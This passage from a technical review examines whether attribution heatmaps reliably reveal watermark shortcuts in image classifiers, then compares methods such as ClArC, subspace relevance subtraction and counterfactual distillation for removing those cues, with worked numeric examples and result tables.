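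This may be an effect of novelty. But the unfamiliar mark also changed these networks' outputs, since their AUROC fell on the balanced test set and fell further on the confounded one. Half the pictures in each set have the mark, so if it had only made the animals harder to recognise, AUROC should have been about the same on both. Most marked pictures in the confounded set show dogs, so the lower AUROC there suggests that, on average, the mark shifted the networks' outputs slightly towards "cat". This explanation is tentative because the results varied considerably between networks.

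If it is right, the relevance on the mark was not simply a mistake. The logo activated some of the filters the networks had learned for cats and dogs. A heatmap that divides up the score for one picture should include that contribution, even though the network never learned to connect watermarks with either animal. Judging by their AUROC, the balanced networks had learned to ignore the mark, which could explain their lower RIW.

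Part of the disagreement is therefore about what "relevant" means. *Null importance* (2026) argues that each notion of relevance needs its own definition of an irrelevant feature. Clark and colleagues count a feature as irrelevant if it has no statistical association with the label. LRP can still assign relevance to such a feature, because an unfamiliar logo can contribute to the score without being associated with any label. But people usually use heatmaps to find shortcuts, so they need to know which associations the model has learned, and a heatmap that accurately describes one output can still mislead them about those associations.

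The researchers could have tested this explanation by comparing RIW with how much the mark changed each picture's score. If the two rose and fell together, the heatmaps would at least reflect the mark's effect on the output. If RIW stayed high where the mark had no effect, the case for conspicuousness would be much stronger.

### An edge filter and inverted colours

To see how much of the pattern could arise without a trained network, Clark and colleagues applied a Laplace filter, a standard edge detector. For each pixel, the filter adds the values of the four neighbours and subtracts four times the pixel's own value. If all five pixels have the value 0.5, the result is 2 − 2 = 0. If the pixel and three of its neighbours have the value 0.9 and the fourth neighbour has 0.5, the result is 3.2 − 3.6 = −0.4, which marks an edge.

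The filter's RIW was about 1.7 with the mark and 1.1 without it. These values are close to those for Integrated Gradients and LRP-ε with the balanced networks, and the maps also looked alike. Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, had already reported that attribution methods can resemble edge filters. The resemblance is a good reason to suspect the heatmaps, but it doesn't prove that a heatmap ignores the network. Networks detect edges too, so an edge that a network uses will be bright in both maps.

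The researchers also repeated the experiment with inverted colour values. They trained new networks on the same pictures, but with 0 as the brightest value and 1 as the darkest, the reverse of the usual encoding. The pictures contained the same information, and the networks performed almost the same as before. The confounded networks again reached an AUROC of 0.92 on matching data and fell to 0.78 on balanced data.

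But with Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, the marked area now received less relevance than the same area without the mark, for all three training sets. With Integrated Gradients, this happened for the confounded and balanced networks. Deconvolution still gave the marked area more relevance for all three training sets. LRP-αβ also did so for the confounded networks and those trained without watermarks. The paper gives conflicting descriptions of the LRP-αβ result for the balanced networks.

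The formula for Integrated Gradients helps to explain the reversal. As Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, the relevance of pixel i is

R_i = (x_i − b_i) × (average slope of the score along the path from b to x)

where x is the picture and b is the reference image. With a reference of zero, the pixel's value multiplies the slope. Suppose a pale pixel has the value 0.9 and the network adds twice this value to the score. The pixel then has a relevance of 1.8. After inversion its value is 0.1, and an equivalent network computes 2 − 2 × 0.1, which is again 1.8. But the pixel's relevance is now only −0.2, and the constant supplies the rest. The two networks give the same output for every picture, although one heatmap shows nine times as much relevance as the other.

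In this example, the two heatmaps differ because the reference is zero. Zero means black before the inversion and white afterwards, so the first heatmap measures how far a pale pixel is from black and the second how far it is from white. A reference of 0.5 would give a relevance of 0.8 both times. Clark and colleagues deliberately used the software's default settings because many people use them, so the result is a fair criticism of common practice, but it doesn't show that every choice of reference would have the same problem.

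A second experiment tested lightness, a cue with no specific location in the picture. Clark and colleagues took 30,000 photographs of animals or vehicles and, in the confounded version, darkened half of the animals and brightened half of the vehicles. The AUROC of networks trained on this version fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when lightness no longer indicated the class. With four of the five methods, the share of relevance on lightness followed how light the picture was, regardless of the training set. The fifth, deconvolution, gave lightness more relevance in both darkened and brightened pictures, but only for the confounded networks, as a method should if it shows what a network has learned.

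### Features that help by cancelling noise

A heatmap can also highlight a feature that the model uses but that by itself contains no information about the label. Statisticians call such a feature a *suppressor*. It improves a prediction by cancelling noise in another feature.

For example, suppose a pale watermark covers two pixels, one on the animal and one on a plain wall. Without the watermark, the animal pixel is 1 for dogs and −1 for cats, relative to medium grey, and the wall pixel is 0. The watermark adds 3 to both pixels. It is equally common on cats and dogs, so the four cases below are equally likely.

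| Picture | Animal pixel | Wall pixel | Animal minus wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, no mark | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Dog, mark | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Cat, no mark | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Cat, mark | 2 | 3 | −1 |

The wall pixel alone cannot distinguish the animals, because it is 0 or 3 equally often for both. A single cut-off on the animal pixel alone classifies at most three out of four images correctly, because a marked cat is brighter than an unmarked dog. Subtracting the wall pixel from the animal pixel removes the mark's effect and gives the right answer every time.

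For this simple model, LRP gives each pixel its value times its weight. In the picture of a marked dog, the animal pixel receives 4 and the wall pixel −3, so 43% of the total absolute relevance is on the wall pixel, which has no information about the label. The model is only correcting for the watermark, but a person might conclude that it uses the watermark to recognise dogs.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, set a general requirement that a method mark a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the label. Drawing on earlier proofs and simulations, they report that LRP, Integrated Gradients, SHAP, LIME and counterfactual explanations all violate this requirement. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) adds that these methods don't distinguish a suppressor from a confounder,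 a feature whose association with the label is misleading. The difference matters because trying to "correct" a model that is only cancelling noise would probably make it worse.

It is less clear how often this happens with real photographs. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) acknowledges that the practical effect is hard to estimate and may vary considerably between applications. In the cat and dog study, suppression can't be the main explanation. Only the balanced and confounded networks could have learned to cancel the mark, so suppression would have made their RIW higher than that of the networks trained without the mark, but it was lower.

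Adding the whole mark to an image can distinguish the two roles. In the example, this raises both pixels by 3 and leaves the output unchanged, whereas adding a mark that the model uses as a sign of dogs would raise the "dog" score. An incomplete edit can mislead, because erasing the mark from the wall but not from the cat changes the output from −1 to 2, and the model labels the cat a dog.

Some newer methods are designed to avoid crediting suppressors. In *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) start with a linear approximation of the model around one picture, then convert its weights into a pattern that shows how each feature varies with the output. In the example, the wall pixel would receive no relevance because it averages 1.5 for both animals, while the animal pixel would keep its relevance because it averages 2.5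 for dogs and 0.5 for cats. The method produced fewer false positives than others on the XAI-TRIS benchmark, whose images contain known informative features.

### Earlier studies with planted cues

Before Clark and colleagues' study, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) compared heatmaps with a planted cue in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. They wrote captions on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, then trained four networks on versions of the dataset that differed in how often a random word replaced the correct caption. To find out what each network relied on, they tested it on pictures without captions. Accuracy on cabs stayed high for all four, so the networks must have relied mainly on the picture.

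The researchers then asked 50 people to judge from heatmaps whether the picture or the caption had mattered more. The heatmaps came from two of the networks, one trained only with correct captions and one only with random captions. They were made with two attribution methods, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad (which averages the score's sensitivity to each pixel over many noisy copies of a picture). People were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. When they saw heatmaps of cabs from the network trained with correct captions, they rated the caption as more important, although that network relied mainly on the picture.

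This study tested heatmaps together with the people reading them, so some of the errors may have come from the readers. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) removed the human judgement and forced the network to use the cue. They took photographs of birds, paired similar species and assigned the two labels at random. They then altered only the pictures with one label, for example by blurring the edges, changing the colour of a stripe or adding a watermark with "IMG" and four random digits. Since the birds were now unrelated to the labels, a network could be accurate only by detecting the alteration.

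Of 100 networks, 70 exceeded 95% accuracy. For these, nearly all the relevance should have been in the area where the alteration could appear. That area took up 40% of the picture, and SHAP, the best of five methods, put 69% of the relevance there on average. Relevance per pixel in the area was therefore about 1.7 times the average for the whole picture, compared with 2.5 if all the relevance had been there. This ratio is similar to the RIW that Clark and colleagues found for networks with no reason to use the mark.

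Zhou and colleagues also found evidence that heatmaps can reflect what a network has learned. As a network's accuracy rose during training, SHAP assigned increasing relevance to the watermark area. When the researchers made the birds informative again, so that a network no longer had to depend on the watermark alone, SHAP assigned less relevance to that area. The watermarks did not change, so their conspicuousness can't explain these trends. But the trends were weak or inconsistent for most other combinations of method and alteration. SHAP also assigned more relevance to watermarks in larger type, even though the networks depended on small ones just as much.

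The two studies used the same gradient-based form of SHAP but different references. Zhou and colleagues compared each picture with the other test pictures, while Clark and colleagues compared it with zero. This may partly explain why SHAP did better in the bird study, and a reference made of real pictures would also have protected it from the effect of inverted colours. However, the bird study also used a larger network and a cue that was the only way to get the right answer, which may also explain the difference.

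Adebayo and colleagues came closest to the design of the cat and dog study. They added a hospital tag, a pair of stripes or a background blur to one class of hand X-rays, knee X-rays or dog photographs. To check what each network had learned, they ran an insertion test: they added the cue to pictures the network had assigned to other classes and counted how many it then assigned to the cue's class. They counted a network as relying on the cue if more than 85% switched, and as normal if fewer than 10% did for every cue and class.

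They then compared each heatmap with an ideal heatmap that placed all the relevance on the cue, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical images. For the tag on hand X-rays, Integrated Gradients scored 0.67 for the network that relied on the tag and 0.46 for the normal one, a useful difference. For the tag on dog photographs, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.79 and 0.77. With the simplest method, which shows only how sensitive the network's output is to each pixel, the normal network's heatmaps were slightly closer to the ideal than the tag-reliant network's (0.76 against 0.71).

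This is strong early support for Clark and colleagues, because the insertion test had shown that the tag rarely changed the normal networks' labels. The 2026 study mainly adds the balanced training set. A normal network in the earlier study might have reacted to the tag because it was unfamiliar, but the balanced networks had often been trained on pictures with the mark, and their heatmaps were still bright there.

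Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a network, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For networks that relied on a planted cue, the median rating was 4 without explanations and 3 with SmoothGrad heatmaps, whether or not the researchers had told people about possible cues. Only people who knew about the cues and had explanations from TCAV, a method by Kim and colleagues that tests a concept the user chooses, clearly rejected the networks (a median of 2). The heatmaps made people more doubtful but did not help them identify the problem.

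*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic. It compares explanations from networks that do and don't use a planted cue, and concludes that some methods may detect cues that nobody suspected. The two views are partly compatible, because two sets of explanations can differ measurably even when a person can't recognise the shortcut in either.

### What this means for the horse tag

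Clark and colleagues use the horse tag as their main example of a success that may be misleading. The tag is conspicuous and appeared mostly with horses, so its brightness in the heatmap may have had little to do with what the classifier had learned. This is a reasonable criticism of the heatmap alone, because Lapuschkin and colleagues did not rule out that possibility by training the same classifier on photographs with the tag spread evenly over all classes.

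But the conclusion that the classifier used the tag doesn't depend on the heatmap, because the edits also support it. Removing the tag made the classifier miss horses, and adding it to a picture of a car made the classifier detect one. Clark and colleagues demonstrated their shortcut in much the same way, by changing which test pictures had the mark and measuring the output. The edits also make it unlikely that the tag was only a suppressor, because adding a complete mark that the classifier merely cancels should not have made it detect a horse in the car picture.

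The horse study also gives some evidence that heatmaps don't simply highlight whatever is conspicuous. If they did, both models' heatmaps should have highlighted the tag in the same photograph, but the deep network's was bright on the horse and not on the tag. This evidence is limited because the network received a smaller, cropped copy of the photograph that may not have contained the whole tag, and the researchers used a different version of LRP for each model.

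The result with inverted colours is also hard to apply to the horse classifier. That classifier uses edge directions instead of pixel values, so a pale tag has no automatic advantage over a dark one, although conspicuous edges could still be a problem. Clark and colleagues matched their LRP-αβ settings to the horse study, but that study used those settings for the deep network, which did not rely on the tag. They tested only one small type of network, so it is unclear how far their findings extend to a Fisher vector classifier.

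Their objection is stronger where the evidence is mainly heatmaps, as with the printed annotations on the COVID-19 X-rays. The grey border on the mountain bike pictures was also bright in the heatmaps, but it turned out to matter very little.

A researcher can rule out a false alarm like the grey border with a few edits. A missed cue is more serious, because nobody will think to test it. In ordinary colours, dark lettering on a bright sky has values near zero, as the pale logo did after the inversion. Integrated Gradients or LRP-ε with default settings could therefore give the lettering less relevance than the sky around it, even if the classifier depends on the lettering.

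## Taking the watermark cue out of a trained model

Researchers can test a mark's effect by editing the image if they can find and replace the mark's pixels. They can also change the classifier instead, so that the mark no longer affects its output. Kauffmann and colleagues did this by switching off filters in CLIP, and Bykov and colleagues did it by leaving out units before they trained a new last layer. However, the filters or units that respond to a watermark usually respond to other features too. In VGG-16, for example, a filter that responded to the watermark on a safe also responded to a puma's whiskers.

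A *direction* is a more precise target. For each picture, a layer produces one number per unit, and together these numbers give the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension per unit. A direction in this space is a fixed mixture of units, such as two parts of one unit and minus one part of another. A watermark may shift every picture's point in roughly the same direction, even if no single unit responds only to watermarks.

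Suppressing a direction also tests what it represents. If the mark then stops affecting the output and the model otherwise behaves as before, the direction carried the cue. The second condition is needed because a network with most of its units switched off would also ignore the mark. This test avoids a problem with editing images, where the edges of a patch or the remains of a badly erased logo can affect the result. But researchers usually name the direction after something they noticed in the pictures they used to find it, and the name can be wrong.

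### Class Artifact Compensation

Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, the revised version of the ImageNet study described earlier, call their method *Class Artifact Compensation* (ClArC). It starts with pictures of one class, divided into those with an artefact and those without. SpRAy can propose the division, but a person has to decide whether the groups really differ by an artefact. The method then has four steps:

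1. Pass both groups through the network up to a chosen layer and record the layer's values.
2. Train a linear classifier to separate the two groups. Its weights, scaled to a length of 1, are the artefact direction v. Kim and colleagues had introduced such directions to measure how sensitive a network is to a concept.
3. Choose a reference point z, which is the average of one of the two groups.
4. Give every picture the same amount of v as the reference point.

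If x is a picture's point, the last step is

h(x) = x − v (vᵀx − vᵀz)

The product vᵀx measures how far the point lies along v. The formula replaces this value with the reference point's value and leaves everything perpendicular to v unchanged.

The *augmentative* version uses the average of the marked pictures as its reference, so it adds the artefact. It does this to randomly chosen training pictures of all classes while the layers above continue training. Because the artefact then appears with every class, it no longer helps to predict any of them. The layers below stay fixed, because otherwise v might come to represent something else. For a simple mark, researchers can paste the mark itself into the training pictures instead of using the direction.

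The *projective* version removes the artefact by using the average of the unmarked pictures. It is a permanent extra step in the network and needs no further training.

### A projection in two dimensions

The earlier two-pixel example shows how the projection works. A pale watermark adds 3 to both a pixel on the animal and a pixel on the wall. If these two values form a layer with two units, and a classifier answers "dog" whenever the animal pixel is above 0.5, it labels the marked cat a dog.

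Marked dogs are at (4, 3) and unmarked dogs at (1, 0). The difference is (3, 3), which scales to the unit vector v = (0.71, 0.71). With the unmarked dogs as the reference z, vᵀz is 0.71. For the marked cat at x = (2, 3), vᵀx is 3.54, which is 2.83 too high. Subtracting 2.83v = (2, 2) moves the cat to (0, 1), and the classifier now labels it correctly.

| Picture | Before projection | After projection | Label before | Label after |
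|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, no mark | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | Dog | Dog |
| Dog, mark | (4, 3) | (1, 0) | Dog | Dog |
| Cat, no mark | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) | Cat | Cat |
| Cat, mark | (2, 3) | (0, 1) | Dog | Cat |

The mark no longer makes a difference, but the projection has also moved the unmarked cat closer to the cut-off, because v is not perpendicular to the difference between dogs and cats. Delzer and Bender call this a notable limitation of the method, which projects all pictures, including those without the artefact. They add that the two directions are less likely to be perpendicular when the dataset is small.

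The example also shows why both groups should come from the same class. Comparing marked dogs with unmarked cats gives a difference of (5, 3). Projecting out this direction would move a marked dog and an unmarked cat to the same point, so no later layer could tell them apart.

The direction that best detects a mark may also be the wrong one to remove. In the example, the wall pixel alone is enough to detect the mark perfectly, because it is 3 with the mark and 0 without. But setting the wall pixel to 0 moves the marked cat from (2, 3) to (2, 0), and the classifier still classifies it as "dog". Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, distinguish a *decoding* direction, which is used to detect whether a concept is present in the layer, from an *encoding* direction, along which the concept changes the layer's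 values. In the example, the decoding direction is (0, 1) and the encoding direction is (0.71, 0.71).

A linear classifier trained to separate marked from unmarked pictures finds a decoding direction. Delzer and Bender also tried an estimate of the encoding direction. If a is a layer's values and q is 1 for marked pictures and 0 for unmarked ones, the estimate is

v = cov(a, q) / var(q)

which equals the average of the marked pictures minus the average of the unmarked ones. In their experiments, projection usually worked better with this estimate.

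### Retraining with the watermark on every class

Anders and colleagues retrained VGG-16 on 100 ImageNet classes for 10 rounds, with a mark pasted into 20% of the training pictures, or 50% in some runs. For comparison, they retrained the same network without the pasted marks. Training with the marks clearly protected the network against the Chinese characters from the "carton" pictures but made little difference for the alibaba mark or the yellow logo on the garbage trucks. Accuracy on the original validation pictures did not visibly fall in any of these cases.

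Retraining reduced the relevance on the Chinese characters in the heatmaps, mostly at the right-hand end, where the characters stood out most against the background. In the comparison network, relevance on the characters rose. Retraining also consistently reduced relevance on the yellow logo. The heatmaps changed similarly in both cases, and only the accuracy test showed that the repair mattered much more for the Chinese characters.

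The gain for the Chinese characters is good evidence that retraining weakened the response to this particular overlay. The researchers pasted in the whole mark instead of estimating a direction for it, so there was no risk of mistaking something else for the watermark and removing that instead. But this also means the result does not show which of the mark's properties the network stopped using.

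Anders and colleagues tested the method on tinted handwritten digits, where the cue was known exactly. Some networks trained with the tint on only one digit class dropped to about 10% accuracy when every test digit was tinted, because they gave nearly every digit the same label. After further training with the tint on all classes, the networks were almost as accurate on tinted digits as on ordinary test data, where they reached about 99%.

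### A test that any direction can pass

For ImageNet, Anders and colleagues tested the projective version on artefacts such as the laptop lid, the grey border on mountain bikes and the mannequin head on stoles. They don't report projecting out the Chinese characters, so their watermark results come from retraining.

Because they could not easily paste a mannequin head into thousands of pictures, they added the estimated direction to the network's internal values for every picture, then checked whether the projection restored the outputs. At one layer, adding the direction lowered the average output for the correct class from 0.91 to 0.48 (out of a maximum of 1) and raised the average for "stole" from 0.11 to 0.53. The projection returned the averages to 0.87 and 0.11.

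The rise for "stole" is informative, because it shows that the direction represents something the network counts as evidence for that class. The recovery is much less informative. For any direction v of length 1 and any amount c,

h(x + cv) = h(x)

The projection cancels anything added along v, whether v represents a mannequin head, a watermark or nothing. Anders and colleagues acknowledge that this recovery is not sufficient evidence.

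In their experiment with photographs of skin lesions, for example, coloured plasters appear only in pictures of harmless moles. The researchers estimated a direction for the plasters directly from the pixels. Adding this direction lowered the average probability of "harmless mole" from 0.51 to 0.00, so it clearly did not represent a sign of that class. It also lowered the average probability of the correct class from 0.97 to 0.38. The projection still brought the two averages back to 0.54 and 0.83.

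A better test is to add the real artefact to the pictures. Anders and colleagues did this with the tinted digits, and the projection made the networks more accurate on them. Projecting out a random direction made the networks much less accurate, so the improvement depended on choosing a suitable direction.

The augmentative version has the same weakness when researchers both train and test it by adding a direction inside the network. In one example, the artefact was a coloured pattern in pictures of the ocarina, a small wind instrument. Retraining made the network much more resistant to the estimated direction, but heatmaps of a real picture showed that relevance had not fallen across the whole pattern. The researchers suspect the direction did not represent the pattern properly.

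### A Chinese-character subspace in VGG-16

Chormai and colleagues found a way to separate the "carton" watermark without first dividing the pictures into marked and unmarked ones. As described earlier, their method divides relevance among perpendicular parts of a layer's activity, called subspaces. Let a be the layer's values and c the relevance of each unit divided by its value. If the columns of a matrix U_k span subspace k, its relevance is

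R_k = (U_kᵀ a)ᵀ (U_kᵀ c)

An algorithm looks for subspaces that are highly relevant in some pictures, while keeping their total relevance reasonably balanced.

The choice of subspaces determines how the score divides. Suppose a = (2, 1) and c = (1, 3), so the total relevance is 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5. Splitting along the two units gives 2 and 3. Splitting along (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) gives 6 and −1. Both splits add up to 5, but removing the larger part would subtract 3 in the first case and 6 in the second. A repair that subtracts relevance therefore depends on finding the right subspace.

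Chormai and colleagues divided a middle layer of VGG-16 into four subspaces for "carton". The fourth subspace's heatmaps clearly highlighted the Chinese characters when they were easy to see. That subspace's relevance distinguished pictures with the watermark from those without it with an AUROC of 0.909, compared with 0.842 for the best of four SpRAy groups.

To repair the network, they subtracted the fourth subspace's relevance from the "carton" output. They found that the subspace also contained contributions unrelated to the watermark, many of them negative. They therefore subtracted only the relevance above its average for training pictures of cartons:

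f′(x) = f(x) − max(0, R₄(x) − average R₄)

If the average is 2 and a marked crate has a value of 5, the "carton" output falls by 3. A picture with a value of 1 keeps its original output.

They tested this on validation pictures of cartons and of four classes that VGG-16 tends to confuse with them: crates, envelopes, packets and safes. When they added Chinese watermarks to a quarter of the pictures that did not show cartons, accuracy fell from about 82% to 76%. Subtracting the fourth subspace's excess relevance raised accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, more than half of the loss. Retraining the last layer on marked pictures raised it by 4.8 points, but this required making such pictures first.

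The test favours any change that lowers the "carton" output, because the researchers added watermarks only to pictures of other things. Subtracting the relevance of any of the four subspaces lowers "carton", but subtracting that of the fourth gave the highest accuracy, so the improvement probably came from something specific to that subspace. The researchers also compared errors on marked and clean pictures, and report that the repaired network misclassified far fewer pictures of other things.

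None of the validation cartons carry the watermark, as Li and colleagues noted, so the test can't show how the repair affects cartons that do. The repair also changes only one output. The "safe" class also responds to Chinese characters, so the model could stop labeling a marked crate "carton" and label it "safe" instead.

The result supports calling this a Chinese-character subspace because it responds to pictures with the characters and contributes to their effect on the "carton" class. Chormai and colleagues tested only Chinese watermarks, so the result doesn't show whether the subspace represents characters or dense white strokes.

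### Faces on which only the watermark's opacity changes

Delzer and Bender put the same mark in the bottom-right corner of every photograph in a collection of celebrity faces and varied only its opacity, from invisible to solid. A network had to decide whether each person was smiling. The planted cue was the mark's opacity, so "watermark" is clearly the wrong name for it.

They made two datasets of 1,000 faces each, 800 for training and 200 for validation. In the first, the mark was bold (more than half opaque) on 98% of the smiling faces and faint on 98% of the others. In the second, it was bold on only 2% of the smiling faces and on half of the others. A bold mark therefore indicates a smile in the first dataset and no smile in the second.

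The networks' accuracy on the validation faces was 94.0% for the first dataset and 77.5% for the second. It fell to 51.3% and 59.4% on a test set divided equally into four groups by expression (smiling or unsmiling) and mark (bold or faint). In the worst group, it was 7.3% and 1.0%.

Labelling these pictures by whether they had a watermark would give them all the same label. The variance of q in the formula for the encoding direction would then be zero, so the formula would give no direction. An ordinary removal test would show an effect, because erasing a bold mark reduces its opacity to zero, but it would not show that the network responds to degrees of opacity. Changing the opacity in small steps would show this.

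Delzer and Bender compared five ways of repairing the networks:

- *Deep Feature Reweighting* retrains the last layer on a small set with equal numbers from each group.
- *Group DRO* (distributionally robust optimisation) retrains all the layers and gives more weight to groups with high error.
- *Projective ClArC* projects out the direction for opacity. Here the researchers also retrained the layers above.
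- *Right Reason ClArC* adds a penalty during training whenever the output is sensitive to changes along that direction.
- *Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* creates counterexamples and adds them to the training data.

The last method generates altered faces that change the network's answer. A teacher then judges whether the person's expression has changed. If the network's answer changed only because the watermark became bolder, the altered face keeps its original label and joins the training set. The network then trains on pictures where the watermark's opacity varies but the smile does not. In practice the teacher would be a person, but Delzer and Bender used a second network, trained on a balanced dataset.

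The table shows test accuracy when the first four methods received the correct opacity labels.

| Method | First dataset, average of groups | First dataset, worst group | Second dataset, average of groups | Second dataset, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 51.3% | 7.3% | 59.4% | 1.0% |
| Deep Feature Reweighting | 57.5% | 34.1% | 58.2% | 1.5% |
| Group DRO | 56.3% | 4.8% | 64.0% | 42.7% |
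| Projective ClArC | 65.9% | 27.6% | 65.6% | 14.3% |
| Right Reason ClArC | 68.7% | 32.6% | 80.5% | 65.4% |
| Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation | 79.6% | 51.2% | 86.6% | 84.4% |

Projection reduced the effect of the watermark's opacity but did not eliminate it. In the second dataset, the repaired network still misclassified about six in seven faces in the worst group. Either the estimated direction captured only part of the cue, or the layers above had learned too little about smiles to classify faces without it. The direction was also hard to estimate because each rare group had only eight training faces.

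The counterexamples worked best, and they don't require anyone to name the cue in advance or label the pictures by it. But the teacher gave this method information that the others did not have. Delzer and Bender assume that a human expert could judge the altered pictures about as reliably as the teacher, which is plausible for smiles but less certain for a medical diagnosis.

In practice, nobody would have the correct opacity labels. Delzer and Bender tried to obtain them with SpRAy, which included sorting the groups by hand. In the first dataset, this placed 30 unsmiling faces in the bold group, but only 6 of them belonged there. The mark is in the same corner of every picture, so the heatmaps differ mainly in how much relevance it receives. Sorting by that difference may be harder than sorting by whether a mark is present. The researchers also mention the mark's small size, its tendency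 to blend into the background and the small number of rare cases.

With these labels, the average for Projective ClArC fell from 65.9% to 64.6%, while the average for Right Reason ClArC fell from 68.7% to 57.0%. Another version of the Right Reason network did about as well as with correct labels, so a poor direction was probably not the main reason for the larger drop. The researchers did not select that version because they had only a few rare validation faces to compare versions on, and some of those were mislabelled.

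### Whatever differs between the two groups

An artefact direction represents the differences between the marked and unmarked pictures, including those that nobody noticed. In the ImageNet class "stole", for example, the pictures with "rounded corners" always show the same person's blue stole. When Anders and colleagues projected out the direction at an early layer, relevance decreased on the corners. When they did so at a later layer, relevance decreased mainly on the blue stole and increased on the corners. They had given both directions the same name because they had estimated them from the same pictures.

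The grey border on the mountain bike pictures presents a similar problem. The pictures in that group also have a watermark, so a direction estimated from them could represent the border, the watermark or both. In another experiment, Anders and colleagues estimated a direction for shirt collars from photographs of men with and without collars. That direction also responded to uncovered ears, and in one photograph of a woman the projection suppressed a pearl necklace.

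Successfully suppressing a direction labelled "watermark" shows that the model used something in that direction, but not that it used the watermark. Pictures with one photographer's watermark may also share a certain camera, a plain background or a favourite pose. If a researcher finds the direction by comparing that photographer's pictures with everyone else's, it will also contain some of these features, and removing it could improve the model for reasons unrelated to the watermark.

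Using two copies of each picture, one with the mark and one without, solves much of this problem because only the mark differs. But the direction still combines all the mark's properties. To separate characters from strokes, a researcher could put Chinese characters on one copy and scrambled strokes of the same thickness, brightness and density on the other. The average difference would leave out most of what the two overlays share. If projecting out that difference ended the characters' effect on "carton", that would be good evidence that the network responded to something beyond dense strokes. If projecting it out changed nothing, the stroke explanation would become more likely.

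*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, by Li and colleagues, found that suppressing one shortcut often made models rely more on others. If a classifier can recognise a waterbird by a watermark or by the water behind it, training it to ignore the watermark can make it rely more on the water. A test of the watermark alone would count this as a success. Researchers should therefore measure the effect of every cue they know about before and after the repair, and include pictures in which none of the cues agrees with the label.
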